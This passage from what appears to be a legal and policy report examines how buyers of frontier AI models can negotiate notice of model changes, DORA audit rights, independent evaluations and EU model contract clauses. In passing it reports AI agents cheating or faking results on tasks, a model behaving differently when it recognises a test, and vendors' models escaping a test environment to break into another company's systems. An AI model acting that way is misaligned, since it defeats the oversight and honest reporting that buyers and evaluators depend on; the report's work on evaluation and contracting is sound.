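| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Publishes a date, usually a year after release, before which it does not plan to retire the model |
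| Microsoft | 60 days for generally available models | May retire a model faster over security or compliance problems |
| Google and Amazon | Their own schedules for the Claude models they operate | Anthropic's dates do not apply to these models |

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised more than the current one. It offered at least six months' notice and a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The current version, *Model deprecations*, calls its dates "tentative". The notice Anthropic gives in practice has also shortened, from about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to between 60 and 62 days in each of its five announcements in 2026.

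Microsoft has also set "not sooner than" dates at launch, typically a year ahead, or 18 months ahead for government customers. Smaller resellers may give much less warning. DigitalOcean, for example, normally emails customers 14 days before a retirement, but may adjust this to follow the developer's schedule.

These periods appear in technical documentation, which the vendor can edit. OpenAI's agreement doesn't mention notice of retirement, but a customer could try to rely on section 12.1, in which OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to its documentation. The agreement defines documentation to include any that OpenAI makes public, and the retirement policy is on OpenAI's developer documentation site, so the customer could argue that retiring GPT-4o after three months breaches the warranty.

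OpenAI would answer that the warranty covers how a service works while it is on sale, not how long OpenAI will sell it. An arbitrator could reasonably accept either reading. OpenAI could also cure the breach by keeping the model running until April. Copying the six-month notice period into the order form would be much simpler. Anthropic's customers need to do this even more, because its terms contain no similar warranty.

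### Five business days to react

Section 2.3 contains OpenAI's main contractual duty to warn customers about changes to its services. If an update "materially reduces the Services functionality", OpenAI must email the customer. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement with 30 days' notice. ConductAtlas' archive shows that the version dated January 2026 keeps this limit.

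OpenAI does not have to send the email before it makes the change. The section also doesn't specify who decides whether a loss is material. If OpenAI thinks a loss isn't material and sends no email, the five-day period never starts, and the customer may have no right to leave. A customer that leaves must end the whole agreement, including services that still work well.

Leaving could also be expensive. Under section 6.1, a customer cannot cancel a minimum commitment unless the agreement specifically permits it. The customer would say that section 2.3 permits this, while OpenAI would point to the charge for leaving early in section 11.3.

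For safety, the main problem is what triggers the duty.

| Change | Must OpenAI give notice under section 2.3? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removes a feature that the buyer's product needs | Yes, if the loss is material |
| A new filter blocks legitimate security research | Possibly |
| An update makes the model much better at breaking into computers | No |
| OpenAI removes a filter on questions about biological weapons | Probably not |
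| New tests show that an unchanged model is more dangerous than OpenAI thought | No |

A customer is therefore more likely to get notice when OpenAI strengthens a safeguard than when it removes one. The customer could argue that a safeguard is itself a function of the service. That argument might work for a filter the customer had switched on, but it would be harder to make for a model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because weakening that tendency lets the model do more.

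### A calendar for a buyer that needs six weeks to retest

Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims. To replace it, the insurer needs two weeks to prepare, six weeks to test the new model, and two weeks to fix problems and switch over. The vendor's notice arrives on Monday 1 March 2027.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Last day to use the right to leave in section 2.3, if it applies |
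| 15 March | The insurer starts testing |
| 16 March | The old model would stop after 15 days' notice, as in ChatGPT |
| 26 April | The tests end |
| 30 April | The old model would stop after 60 days' notice |
| 10 May | The insurer is ready to switch |
| 1 June | The old model would stop after three months' notice |
| 5 July | The insurer is ready to switch if the first replacement failed and it had to test another |
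| 1 September | The old model would stop after six months' notice |

Under section 2.3, the insurer's deadline for deciding whether to leave falls seven weeks before it has its test results. With sixty days' notice, the insurer has only four days to make repairs that take two weeks. Three months' notice is enough only if the first replacement model passes the tests.

On the same schedule, an insurer that started work the day OpenAI announced the GPT-4o shutdown would be ready on 23 December, about three weeks before the deadline. Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January. An insurer that started work the day of that notice would be ready on 1 February, ten days too late.

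### A clause on changes and retirement

A buyer could ask for the following:

> (1) Vendor will keep each model version named in the order form available until the date stated there, and will give Buyer at least six months' notice before retiring it.
>
> (2) Vendor will give Buyer at least 90 days' notice before it (a) changes a model in a way that could materially affect Buyer's use, (b) removes or weakens a safeguard, or (c) gives a model a capability that Vendor's safety framework treats as dangerous. This covers every model Buyer uses and includes changes to filters, instructions and routing, even if the model's name stays the same.
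>
> (3) If Vendor learns that a model Buyer uses is materially more dangerous than its published test results showed, it will tell Buyer within 72 hours.
>
> (4) Vendor will send each notice by email, describe the change and its effect on safety, and include relevant test results. Buyer may use both the old and the new version during the notice period.
>
> (5) Vendor may strengthen a safeguard or withdraw a model immediately if waiting would create a serious risk of harm or break the law. Vendor will go no further than the risk or the law requires, and will explain the change to Buyer within 72 hours.
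>
> (6) Buyer may terminate the affected services within 120 days of a notice under paragraphs 1 to 3, or of learning that Vendor failed to give one. After a change under paragraph 5, Buyer may terminate only if the change prevents an important lawful use for more than 30 days. In either case, Vendor will refund prepaid fees for the unused period and cancel the corresponding minimum commitment.

OpenAI would have little basis for calling six months' notice unreasonable, since it publishes that period itself. Anthropic might object more strongly because it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones. In that case, a buyer could accept a shorter notice period and pay for dedicated capacity if it needs the model for longer.

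The vendor may also object that 90 days' notice is too long for small improvements. It can avoid most of these notices by leaving the buyer's version unchanged and releasing the improvement under a new name, as it already does with snapshots. The third paragraph requires notice even when the model hasn't changed, because a vendor may discover a danger only after release.

A vendor can still weaken a safeguard after giving notice. The insurer could add its own filter or have a person check more of the replies, but neither would stop a criminal from using the same model through another account. Outsiders would benefit mainly if having to explain the change to customers led the vendor to reconsider it.

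### Safety fixes that cannot wait

Suppose attackers find a prompt that makes a model help them break into hospitals' systems. If the vendor had to give 90 days' notice of every change, it would have to either break its contracts or leave the weakness open for three months. Other attackers might also learn of the weakness from the notice. The vendor should fix the problem first and explain it to customers afterwards.

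Vendors already reserve the right to retire a model in an emergency. Microsoft can do so if it finds a security or compliance problem. In August, OpenAI stated in its policy that it would give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the current page no longer includes that sentence.

A vendor could misuse the exception by presenting a change made to save money as a safety measure. The draft makes this harder by requiring an explanation within 72 hours and by limiting the change to what is needed to address the risk. If blocking one type of request would stop the attacks on hospitals, the vendor could not use those attacks as a reason to retire the whole model.

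The buyer should not get a refund after every urgent fix, because that would give the vendor a financial reason to delay fixes. If a new filter stopped an insurer's claims software for two days, the insurer would have to accept the disruption. If the filter still blocked legitimate claims after 30 days, the insurer could end the contract without paying for a service it could no longer use.

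## Audit and outside evaluation: what banks can demand under EU law

A buyer has to trust a vendor's test results unless someone other than the vendor is allowed to check them. EU banks and insurers can insist on checks more easily than most private buyers because the law requires them to write inspection rights into their technology contracts. Those rights work well for checking a vendor's information security but cover only part of what a model might do.

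### The clauses that DORA requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is an EU regulation meant to keep financial firms running when their technology fails or is attacked. It entered into force on 16 January 2023 and, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*, has applied since 17 January 2025. Financial firms are responsible for including the required clauses in their contracts, so a bank that signs a contract without them breaks the law, but the vendor generally does not.

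Article 30 (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) lists clauses required in every contract for technology services, and additional clauses for services that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. A bank needs only the basic clauses if it uses Claude to draft advertisements, but probably needs both sets if it uses Claude to screen payments for fraud.

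| Subject | Every technology contract | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels | A description of the service and its levels | Precise targets that the bank can monitor |
| Incidents | Help from the vendor, free or at a price fixed in advance | Notice of developments that could materially affect the service |
| Inspection | Full cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Access, inspection and audit by the bank, its appointee or its supervisor |
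| Security tests | Terms for joining the bank's security training | Participation in simulated attacks on the bank |
| Leaving | Termination rights, notice periods and return of data | A transition period in which the vendor keeps providing the service |

Article 28 adds four situations in which the bank must be able to terminate the contract: a significant breach, changes that could alter the vendor's performance, evidence of weak technology risk management, and an arrangement that stops the supervisor from doing its job. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a bank could have argued that the failed test environment was evidence of weak risk management. OpenAI would have answered that its customers' data was safe, and the article does emphasize data most. For critical functions, the bank also needs a tested plan for moving to another supplier.

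Article 30 requires the full contract to be in one written document in a durable format. This gives a bank a legal reason to ask for a complete, fixed copy of the vendor's online terms.

### What the vendors offer

OpenAI's standard agreement does not meet these requirements for a critical function. Under section 5.2, OpenAI provides yearly audit reports on request, but they cover only the design and effectiveness of its security policies, procedures and controls. The reports are confidential, so a bank could give them to a supervisor with a legal right to them, but could not show them to another bank's experts for a second opinion.

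OpenAI's data processing addendum also lets a customer audit or inspect how OpenAI handles personal data, but at most once a year and only to confirm that OpenAI follows the addendum. Where data protection law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. DORA, by contrast, requires "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", which other contract terms may not limit. Section 11.3 of the main agreement also conflicts with DORA, because the customer's right to use the service ends immediately on termination, with no transition period.

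A bank therefore needs an addendum. Microsoft's *DORA-Finanzdienstleistungen-Addendum* (2024) supplements its existing terms for financial customers, but only to the extent that DORA applies to the customer and requires the extra terms. Microsoft could refuse a bank's request to test a model for dangerous capabilities unless the bank showed that DORA required the test. Google and Amazon also offer special terms to their financial cloud customers. OpenAI's agreement mentions an addendum for health data in its security and privacy section, but none for banks, so a bank that deals with OpenAI directly has to ask for one.

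Buying a model through a cloud company may also weaken the audit right. If Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model itself, the bank can inspect Microsoft's operations. But OpenAI, which trained and tested the model, may not count as a subcontractor for the service.

The "unrestricted" audit right also has limits. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights. A vendor could offer a certificate or an audit shared among several banks. No bank appears to have published an account of auditing OpenAI or Anthropic under DORA, so it is hard to judge how useful the right is in practice.

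Vendors may also resist by charging fees or by arguing that a bank's demands are disproportionate. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, received a question about whether technology providers may charge financial firms merely for signing a DORA addendum, but rejected it without answering. Goodwin, a law firm that acts for technology providers, advises them in *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) to hold banks to the principle of proportionality, under which demands should fit the bank's size and risks. The firm also expects banks to ask how model development is governed and what limitations and failure modes the models have. Those questions go beyond an ordinary security audit, but a vendor can answer them in writing without allowing any testing.

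A bank can point out that OpenAI requires its own suppliers to keep audit records for all the systems they use to serve it, and to reimburse certain costs after a security incident.

### Direct supervision of critical providers

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities supervise a technology company directly if enough of the financial system depends on it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that regulators worry about an outage at a provider that many banks use. The authorities named the first 19 companies on 18 November 2025. To choose them, they started with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025).

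FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* reports that the list includes the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services and the London Stock Exchange Group. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* also mentions Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but they may join it. At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria eventually, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). They gave no timetable. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest. A company can apply for designation, and the authorities then have six months to decide. A developer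 might well prefer one supervisor's inspections to requests from hundreds of banks, but the banks would still have their own duties.

The supervisor of a designated company can demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations. These powers could have a modest effect on a developer whose researchers work mostly in the United States. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

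So far the supervisors have also concentrated on a different danger, which is that attackers will use frontier models to find and exploit weaknesses faster. In July 2026 the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) urged financial firms to prepare for such attacks with measures including quicker software fixes, continuous monitoring and better backups. It also asks firms to review their risk limits for their own use of frontier models, but it does not ask a bank to test whether the model it buys misbehaves. The authorities have begun adding AI-related risks to the method they use to examine designated companies. Those examinations could eventually cover model behaviour, but the plans for 2027 mostly concern how well the companies withstand AI-assisted attacks.

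### Security audits and model evaluations

A security audit checks whether a company's controls work as the company described them. For example, an auditor might compare a sample of departures from OpenAI with its access records to see whether employees lose access when they leave. Such controls change slowly, so a yearly audit report is often enough.

In a model evaluation, the tester gives a model tasks and records what it does. To measure hacking ability, the tester might have the model attack a practice network several hundred times and count how often it breaks in. To look for misbehaviour, the tester might assign work that the model cannot finish honestly and see whether it fakes the result. The findings apply to one version of the model under the conditions tested, so each new version needs new tests.

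A vendor could therefore pass every security audit while selling a model that fakes its work or gives expert help to criminals. Security audits and outside evaluations overlap mainly where the vendor has to contain a model or protect it from theft. For example, an auditor who had examined the network around OpenAI's July tests might have found the escape route before the models found it.

### Could DORA's wording cover model evaluations?

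| What the bank wants to know | Does DORA cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who at the vendor can read the bank's prompts | Yes | It is an ordinary subject for an audit |
| Whether a criminal can trick the bank's payments agent | Very likely | The bank must test the systems behind its critical functions every year |
| Whether the agent fakes its results | Probably, for a critical function | The bank has a right to monitor the vendor's performance |
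| Whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon | Probably not | The danger has little to do with the bank's service |
| Whether the vendor's unreleased models escape from tests | In part | An escape may reveal weak security |

A bank has a good argument for testing how a model behaves in the bank's own systems. Article 25's list of suitable tests includes scenario-based, performance and penetration tests, and the words "such as" show that the list is not exhaustive. If a bank lets a model prepare payments, trying to trick it with a forged invoice is clearly a scenario-based test. The bank would still need the vendor's written permission to try to get around the model's safeguards, but when asking, it could say that its regulator expects the test.

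The audit right might extend to the model itself, since the model is most of what a bank buys from Anthropic. Article 28 also requires a bank to check that its auditors have the skills to examine technically complex services. For a frontier model, that could mean auditors who know how to evaluate it.

The vendor can reasonably reply that DORA grants the audit right as part of a right to monitor the vendor's performance, and that a model's knowledge of biology doesn't affect how well it screens payments. It can also reply that Article 28 requires banks to follow "commonly accepted audit standards", which hardly exist yet for dangerous capabilities. The right to copy documents on site suggests that lawmakers had inspectors and paperwork in mind, and they probably did not expect a bank to run experiments on a model without safeguards.

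The bank seems to have a stronger case than the vendor on risks to its own systems, but a weaker one on dangers to outsiders. No court appears to have decided the question. A bank that wants the wider tests should name them in the contract, since DORA may not entitle it to them.

The duty to give notice may help slightly. For a critical function, the vendor must report anything that might materially affect its ability to provide the service at the agreed level. When the US government temporarily blocked Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a bank that relied on the model for fraud checks would have been entitled to a warning as soon as Anthropic expected the block. A dangerous test result likely to lead to such a block could arguably trigger the same duty.

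### Who gets deeper access

Government institutes and a few specialist organisations get access that a bank would probably not get under DORA. Developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and the terms vary.

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI wrote in September that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A bank's auditor who looked only at written controls would probably have missed this attack, because it depended on how the model reacted.

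The UK AI Security Institute also received more access than customers do. For its work on safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave it versions of a model with some protections removed and let the institute read the reasoning of the system that monitored for misuse. Testers need such versions of the model because a refusal shows only that the safeguard held that time, not what the model could do for someone who got past it.

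METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, evaluated GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition in the report. A buyer who relies on such a report should find out whether the vendor could have blocked it.

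In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, objects that Europe had already put much of this into law in August 2025. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators in the company, where they could see work on models that no customer can buy. The evaluators' value to a buyer will depend on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they may publish their findings without Anthropic's consent.

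Vendors have good reasons not to give every customer this access. A model without safeguards is dangerous if someone steals or misuses it, and few banks employ people who could test it properly. A bank that wants deep testing should therefore ask the vendor to give a competent evaluator access and share the findings.

### Making an evaluation a condition of purchase

A buyer can do this without forcing the vendor to accept a test. It can refuse to pay for a new model until someone independent has tested it:

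> (1) Buyer need not use or pay for a new model until an evaluator listed in the attachments has tested it for the capabilities and behaviours listed there, and Buyer has received the findings. If Vendor retires Buyer's current model before then, Buyer may terminate, Vendor will refund prepaid fees for the unused period, and Buyer owes no further minimum commitment.
>
> (2) Vendor will offer the evaluator at least four weeks' access before release, including access to a version without safeguards and to the model's reasoning, and will answer reasonable questions about the model's training. Vendor will not train on the evaluator's test questions, or keep them after the tests end.
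>
> (3) The evaluator may publish its findings without Vendor's approval. Vendor may first ask it to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
>
> (4) Buyer may commission and direct the tests jointly with other customers.
>
> (5) If no listed evaluator is available, the parties will agree on another within 30 days. Vendor is not in breach because an evaluator declines.

The first paragraph requires a test but does not set a pass mark. If the evaluator found that the model was very good at breaking into networks, the bank could still buy it and add its own controls. Outsiders would benefit from the published findings even if the bank bought the model.

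The right to publish may be the hardest part to get. Vendors fear that a report will reveal secrets or give criminals useful information, and the third paragraph addresses both concerns. A vendor that still refuses to allow a full report could let the evaluator publish a short statement of what was tested, what access the evaluator had and whether the evaluator found serious problems.

The list should not consist only of government institutes, which choose their own priorities, may have to keep findings secret for national security reasons, and have no duty to help a bank's purchasing department. The fifth paragraph is there because the vendor cannot control these institutes either.

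Banks could save money by evaluating a vendor's model together, and DORA offers a precedent. When a simulated attack might harm the vendor's other customers, the vendor can hire an outside tester itself, and one bank directs the test on behalf of several. DORA requires these testers to have proven expertise and insurance against their own negligence. If a thorough evaluation of a new model cost €1.5 million, 20 banks sharing the bill would each pay €75,000, and the vendor would have to admit one tester instead of 20.

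Banks have already negotiated with Anthropic as a group over data retention. They are also an important market: nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Competition law restricts collective boycotts, so banks would need legal advice before jointly refusing to buy a model. Sharing the cost of a test is much less likely to cause legal problems.

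A vendor that already works with outside evaluators could accept most of the clause with little extra burden, and has less reason to refuse than one that would be admitting them for the first time. The main drawback would be the four-week delay, which is long when a competitor is about to release its own model, although the vendor could also use the time for its internal tests.

### Public test scores as thresholds

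A buyer that can't afford its own evaluation could use someone else's published results. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
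| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If an agent that reconciles accounts cheats by inventing an entry to make the totals match, the bank may not notice until the money is gone. A contract could therefore require a cheating rate below 5% of runs for every model the bank uses. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would qualify, but Gemini 4 Neon would not. The threshold should apply to each model rather than to the vendor as a whole, because Google's two models cheat at very different rates.

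A model whose cheating rate is close to a fixed threshold can pass or fail by chance. Suppose a tester ran each of the 25 scenarios 20 times, 500 runs in all, and a model cheated in 4.1% of them. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be the square root of 0.041 × 0.959 ÷ 500, or about 0.9 percentage points. The model's true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 5.8%, so it might fail the next round without having changed. With 2,000 runs, the range would narrow to about 3.2–5.0%. Runs of the same scenario tend to resemble each other, which makes the real uncertainty larger. A contract should set a minimum number of runs and allow a second round before anyone can terminate.

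The more serious problem is that a vendor with revenue at stake might train its models on the test. A model could learn not to cheat in those 25 scenarios and still cheat elsewhere. It might also behave better when it recognises a test. During evaluations in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought someone was testing it. The model's score would improve, but the bank would be no safer and the public would lose a useful measurement.

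Secret questions reduce this risk, but only if the vendor does not keep them. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Claude Fable 5, and the draft clause bars the vendor from keeping a tester's questions or training on them. The tester should also replace its scenarios regularly, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. A contract could solve that by requiring the tester to run the old and new models on the same fresh scenarios, and by setting the limit relative to the old model's score.

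The buyer also has to choose a test that matches the danger. A model that never cheats on its assignments might still be highly capable of breaking into hospitals' computers and willing to do it for anyone who asks. Gray Swan's figures could help a bank choose an honest bookkeeping agent, but a buyer worried about harm to outsiders would also need tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them.

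If the model misses a threshold, the contract should first require a person to review the model's work, or let the bank stay on its previous model at no extra cost. The bank could then terminate if the vendor hasn't corrected the problem within, say, 60 days. If one bad score immediately ended a large contract, the vendor would have a much stronger reason to train for the test, and perhaps to stop cooperating with the tester.

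## The EU's model contractual clauses for AI and who uses them

Most companies, unlike banks, can't cite a law when they ask a vendor for audit rights, so they have to start from a template. The European Commission's procurement community publishes model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, and some lawyers recommend them to private companies too. The clauses include useful duties on testing, audit and correction, but they suit a system built for one purpose better than a frontier model. There is little evidence that private buyers use them.

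### Origin and versions

The clauses grew out of standard terms that Amsterdam wrote in 2018 for buying algorithms. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) adapted them to the AI Act, which EU lawmakers were still negotiating. *Unclear on AI Contracting in the EU* (Privacy World, 2023) says that until then, people drafting AI contracts had no authoritative text to compare their wording with.

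The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* dates the first version of the clauses to 29 September 2023. The update, which follows the final text of the AI Act, came out on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The full form is for "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses such as hiring and some medical devices. A light form covers other systems, and a commentary explains how to use both.

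The 2023 full form made two parts optional: a quality management system and a check by the supplier that the product meets the requirements. The 2025 form includes both by default. Even so, Sanchez-Graells calls the update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*.

The clauses are voluntary for public bodies, and the Commission does not treat them as its official position. They form a schedule to a main contract, which has to cover matters such as price, liability and governing law.

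### What the high-risk form requires

Suppose a city buys software that ranks applications for social housing. Under Article 2 of the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the supplier must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before delivery, reduce them, and test the system against thresholds set in advance. If the city asks, the supplier must also test the system in the city's environment. The supplier must keep reviewing the risks until the contract ends and promptly send the city each new version of its risk documents.

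The technical documentation must describe the system's design, computing resources and training data. It must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. These logs and reports are the closest the clauses come to giving a buyer the vendor's raw safety results.

Article 7 covers human oversight. The city's staff must be able to understand the system's limits, override its rankings and halt it with a stop button or something similar.

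Article 20 lets the city audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier must open its premises and make staff available for interviews, and the city may publish the conclusions. The city pays the auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. A supplier that misses the deadline for fixing a defect is automatically in default.

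The terms on incidents are weaker. Article 10 requires the supplier to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, and the city can ask for a copy of them. No clause specifically requires the supplier to tell the city about an incident. Under Article 13, a supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the city. This would cover housing software that began to discriminate against disabled applicants, but not an unreleased model that escaped from a test, because the city never bought that model.

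### The clauses applied to a frontier model

If the city wrote its own housing software and sent requests to a frontier model through an API, the model's developer would have to sign the clauses as the supplier.

| Clause | Difficulty | Could the developer accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the risks of the intended purpose | The developer built the model for thousands of purposes | Only for the model's general risks |
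| Use training data that suit the purpose, and hand them over on request | The data served no single purpose, and the developer keeps them secret | No, though the parties can exclude the handover |
| Supply full technical documentation | It would reveal the model's design | Only a summary |
| Keep logs for the whole contract | This conflicts with deletion after 30 days and with zero data retention | No, but the city can keep its own |
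| Build in human oversight | The city's software decides who sees the model's replies | No |
| Allow audits on site | Thousands of customers could ask | Perhaps through one shared auditor |
| Use the city's data only to perform the contract | The developer also checks prompts for misuse | With an exception for those checks |
| Have procedures for serious incidents | None, if it follows the EU's code of practice | Yes, unchanged |

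The developer could also accept some optional clauses unchanged, such as writing the documentation in English.

Much of the form depends on a "Delivery", the moment when the supplier declares that the system meets all agreed conditions and is ready for use. A model offered through an API has no separate Delivery for each customer, and the developer may change it later. After a substantial modification, the supplier must repeat its conformity check and update the documents. But the clauses do not require advance notice, so on this point they give the city less than OpenAI's published retirement policy does.

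Baker McKenzie suggests that public bodies could use the light form to buy foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. That would avoid many of the developer's objections, but mainly because the light form contains fewer duties. Sanchez-Graells points out that the 2023 light form had no default terms on quality management, corrective action or audit.

The risk clause and the audit would do little about catastrophic risk, because the supplier only has to consider the intended use and foreseeable misuse of the city's housing software. That does not include a criminal using the same model through another account to get help with a weapon.

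### Filling in the blank annexes

Article 8 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, safety and cybersecurity, but leaves the details to two annexes. The annex on accuracy is blank, and the one on safety contains only general guidance. Sanchez-Graells therefore calls the clauses an "empty regulatory shell". Most public bodies lack the expertise to fill in the annexes and will probably accept whatever the supplier proposes, while the few that could write good requirements hardly need the template.

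The blank space could still be useful to a buyer that knows what it wants. For example, it could add this to the annex on safety:

> Before Delivery, and before moving the buyer to a new model, Supplier will have an independent organisation test the underlying model's ability to help anyone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack, and will give the buyer the results.

The rest of the form would then support this sentence. Article 9 requires the supplier to comply until the contract ends, Article 13 requires it to correct failures, and Article 20 lets the buyer audit it and set a deadline.

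A public body might have trouble using this wording. EU procurement law requires contract conditions to be linked to what the body is buying, and a supplier could argue that biological attacks have nothing to do with housing. A private company that borrowed the clauses would not face that restriction.

### Article 25(4) of the AI Act

Many public bodies will buy a finished product from a software company that builds on a model such as Claude. That company is the "provider" of the high-risk system and has most of the duties under the AI Act, but it cannot explain how Anthropic trained and tested the model.

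The rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 25(4)* requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The rule therefore also covers a developer that lets anyone download its general-purpose model, although the developer may never deal with most of the companies that build on it.

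CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that the Act does not further specify what the supplier must provide. A company that sells hiring software could ask Anthropic for test results on bias, and Anthropic could answer that its published documentation is enough. The article would hardly support a request for biological weapons tests, because the company doesn't need them to show that its hiring software complies.

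The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it is not required to. Recital 90 of the AI Act likewise says that the Commission "could" develop them. Such terms would be separate from the public buyers' clauses and might suit frontier models better, since they would be written for companies that supply one component of a larger system. The AI Office does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026.

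The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, has also made them less urgent. The National Law Review reported in July that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers can cite the coming duties in negotiations now, but a model developer has little reason to hurry.

### Templates for private companies

Bonterms and Common Paper publish free standard contracts. Twelve Labs' *Bonterms AI Standard Clauses (v1.0)* is a vendor's completed copy of the Bonterms form, which covers training on customers' data, ownership of the output, and copyright. Its rules on misuse bind the customer, who must not use the AI for "harmful or unethical" purposes. Common Paper's *AI Addendum* covers much the same subjects and makes the customer responsible for human oversight in regulated industries. Neither template contains a term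 on catastrophic risk, safety incidents, or outside evaluation.

The *AI Clauses Project* (2023), from the Society for Computers and Law, provides wording that favours the customer alongside wording that favours the supplier. One customer clause requires the supplier to have permission to use the training data. The supplier's version omits this clause because it is written for a "ready to use model", which is what frontier developers sell.

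*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026) contains a newer template that comes much closer to meeting the five demands. Its authors, who include in-house lawyers at Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Caterpillar and Capital One, wrote it for the Intellectual Property Owners Association.

| Demand | EU high-risk form | Bridge and colleagues' toolkit |
|---|---|---|
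| Adherence to a safety framework | Only the supplier's own risk and quality systems | Nothing specific |
| Incident notice | Notice if the system stops meeting the clauses | Within 24 hours of discovery, for attacks on the model and data breaches |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly audit of compliance with the clauses | Yearly audit of security |
| Notice of model changes | Updated documents after a substantial modification | Prompt notice of material changes, and the right to keep a version for 12 months |
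| Termination rights | Left mainly to the main contract | Without penalty after repeated service failures or a change that degrades the service |

The toolkit's incident clause mostly concerns attacks against a model, so it would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But it covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Thieves who copied a frontier model could remove its safeguards and use it against anyone. The clause would require the vendor to tell the customer within a day of discovering the theft, so it also serves the safety of people outside the contract.

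Other parts of the toolkit could weaken safety. It caps how often the model may refuse permitted requests. Suppose the cap is 2%, and a new filter against biological weapons blocks 5% of a drug company's permitted requests. After two measurement periods in a row above the cap, the company may end the contract and recover prepaid fees, which gives the vendor a financial reason to loosen the filter. The customer may also reject a change that degrades the service and stay on the old version. The toolkit states no exception for urgent safety fixes, so a buyer that copies these terms should add one.

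The toolkit also includes a promise that the service will meet the "Safety" levels in an attached exhibit, but the exhibit doesn't set any. It covers availability, speed, accuracy, invented facts and refusals. A buyer could add a safety level, such as a limit on how often an agent cheats.

The *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* (Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, 2024), drafted with an American Bar Association task force, contains the broadest warranty, under which the vendor promises that its system will not cause "any Harm" to any person or organisation. Read literally, this covers a single piece of bad advice as well as a catastrophe, so a frontier developer would almost certainly refuse it. The vendor's indemnity in the addendum does not cover breaches of that warranty as such.

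A template can address harm to outsiders. For example, a list of Bonterms documents on git.law includes an addendum for adding climate commitments to a commercial contract, but nothing comparable for dangerous AI capabilities. Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* applies Google's "Enhanced Safety Protocols" to the customer, regardless of some choices the customer made earlier, so it doesn't fill this gap despite its title.

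### Who uses the templates

No public survey or count appears to show how many private companies use the EU clauses. Wall's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes them as "rapidly becoming" a reliable source of best practice for private contracts, but this is one lawyer's opinion. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* recommends them as a practical tool for private companies, which does not show that companies use them.

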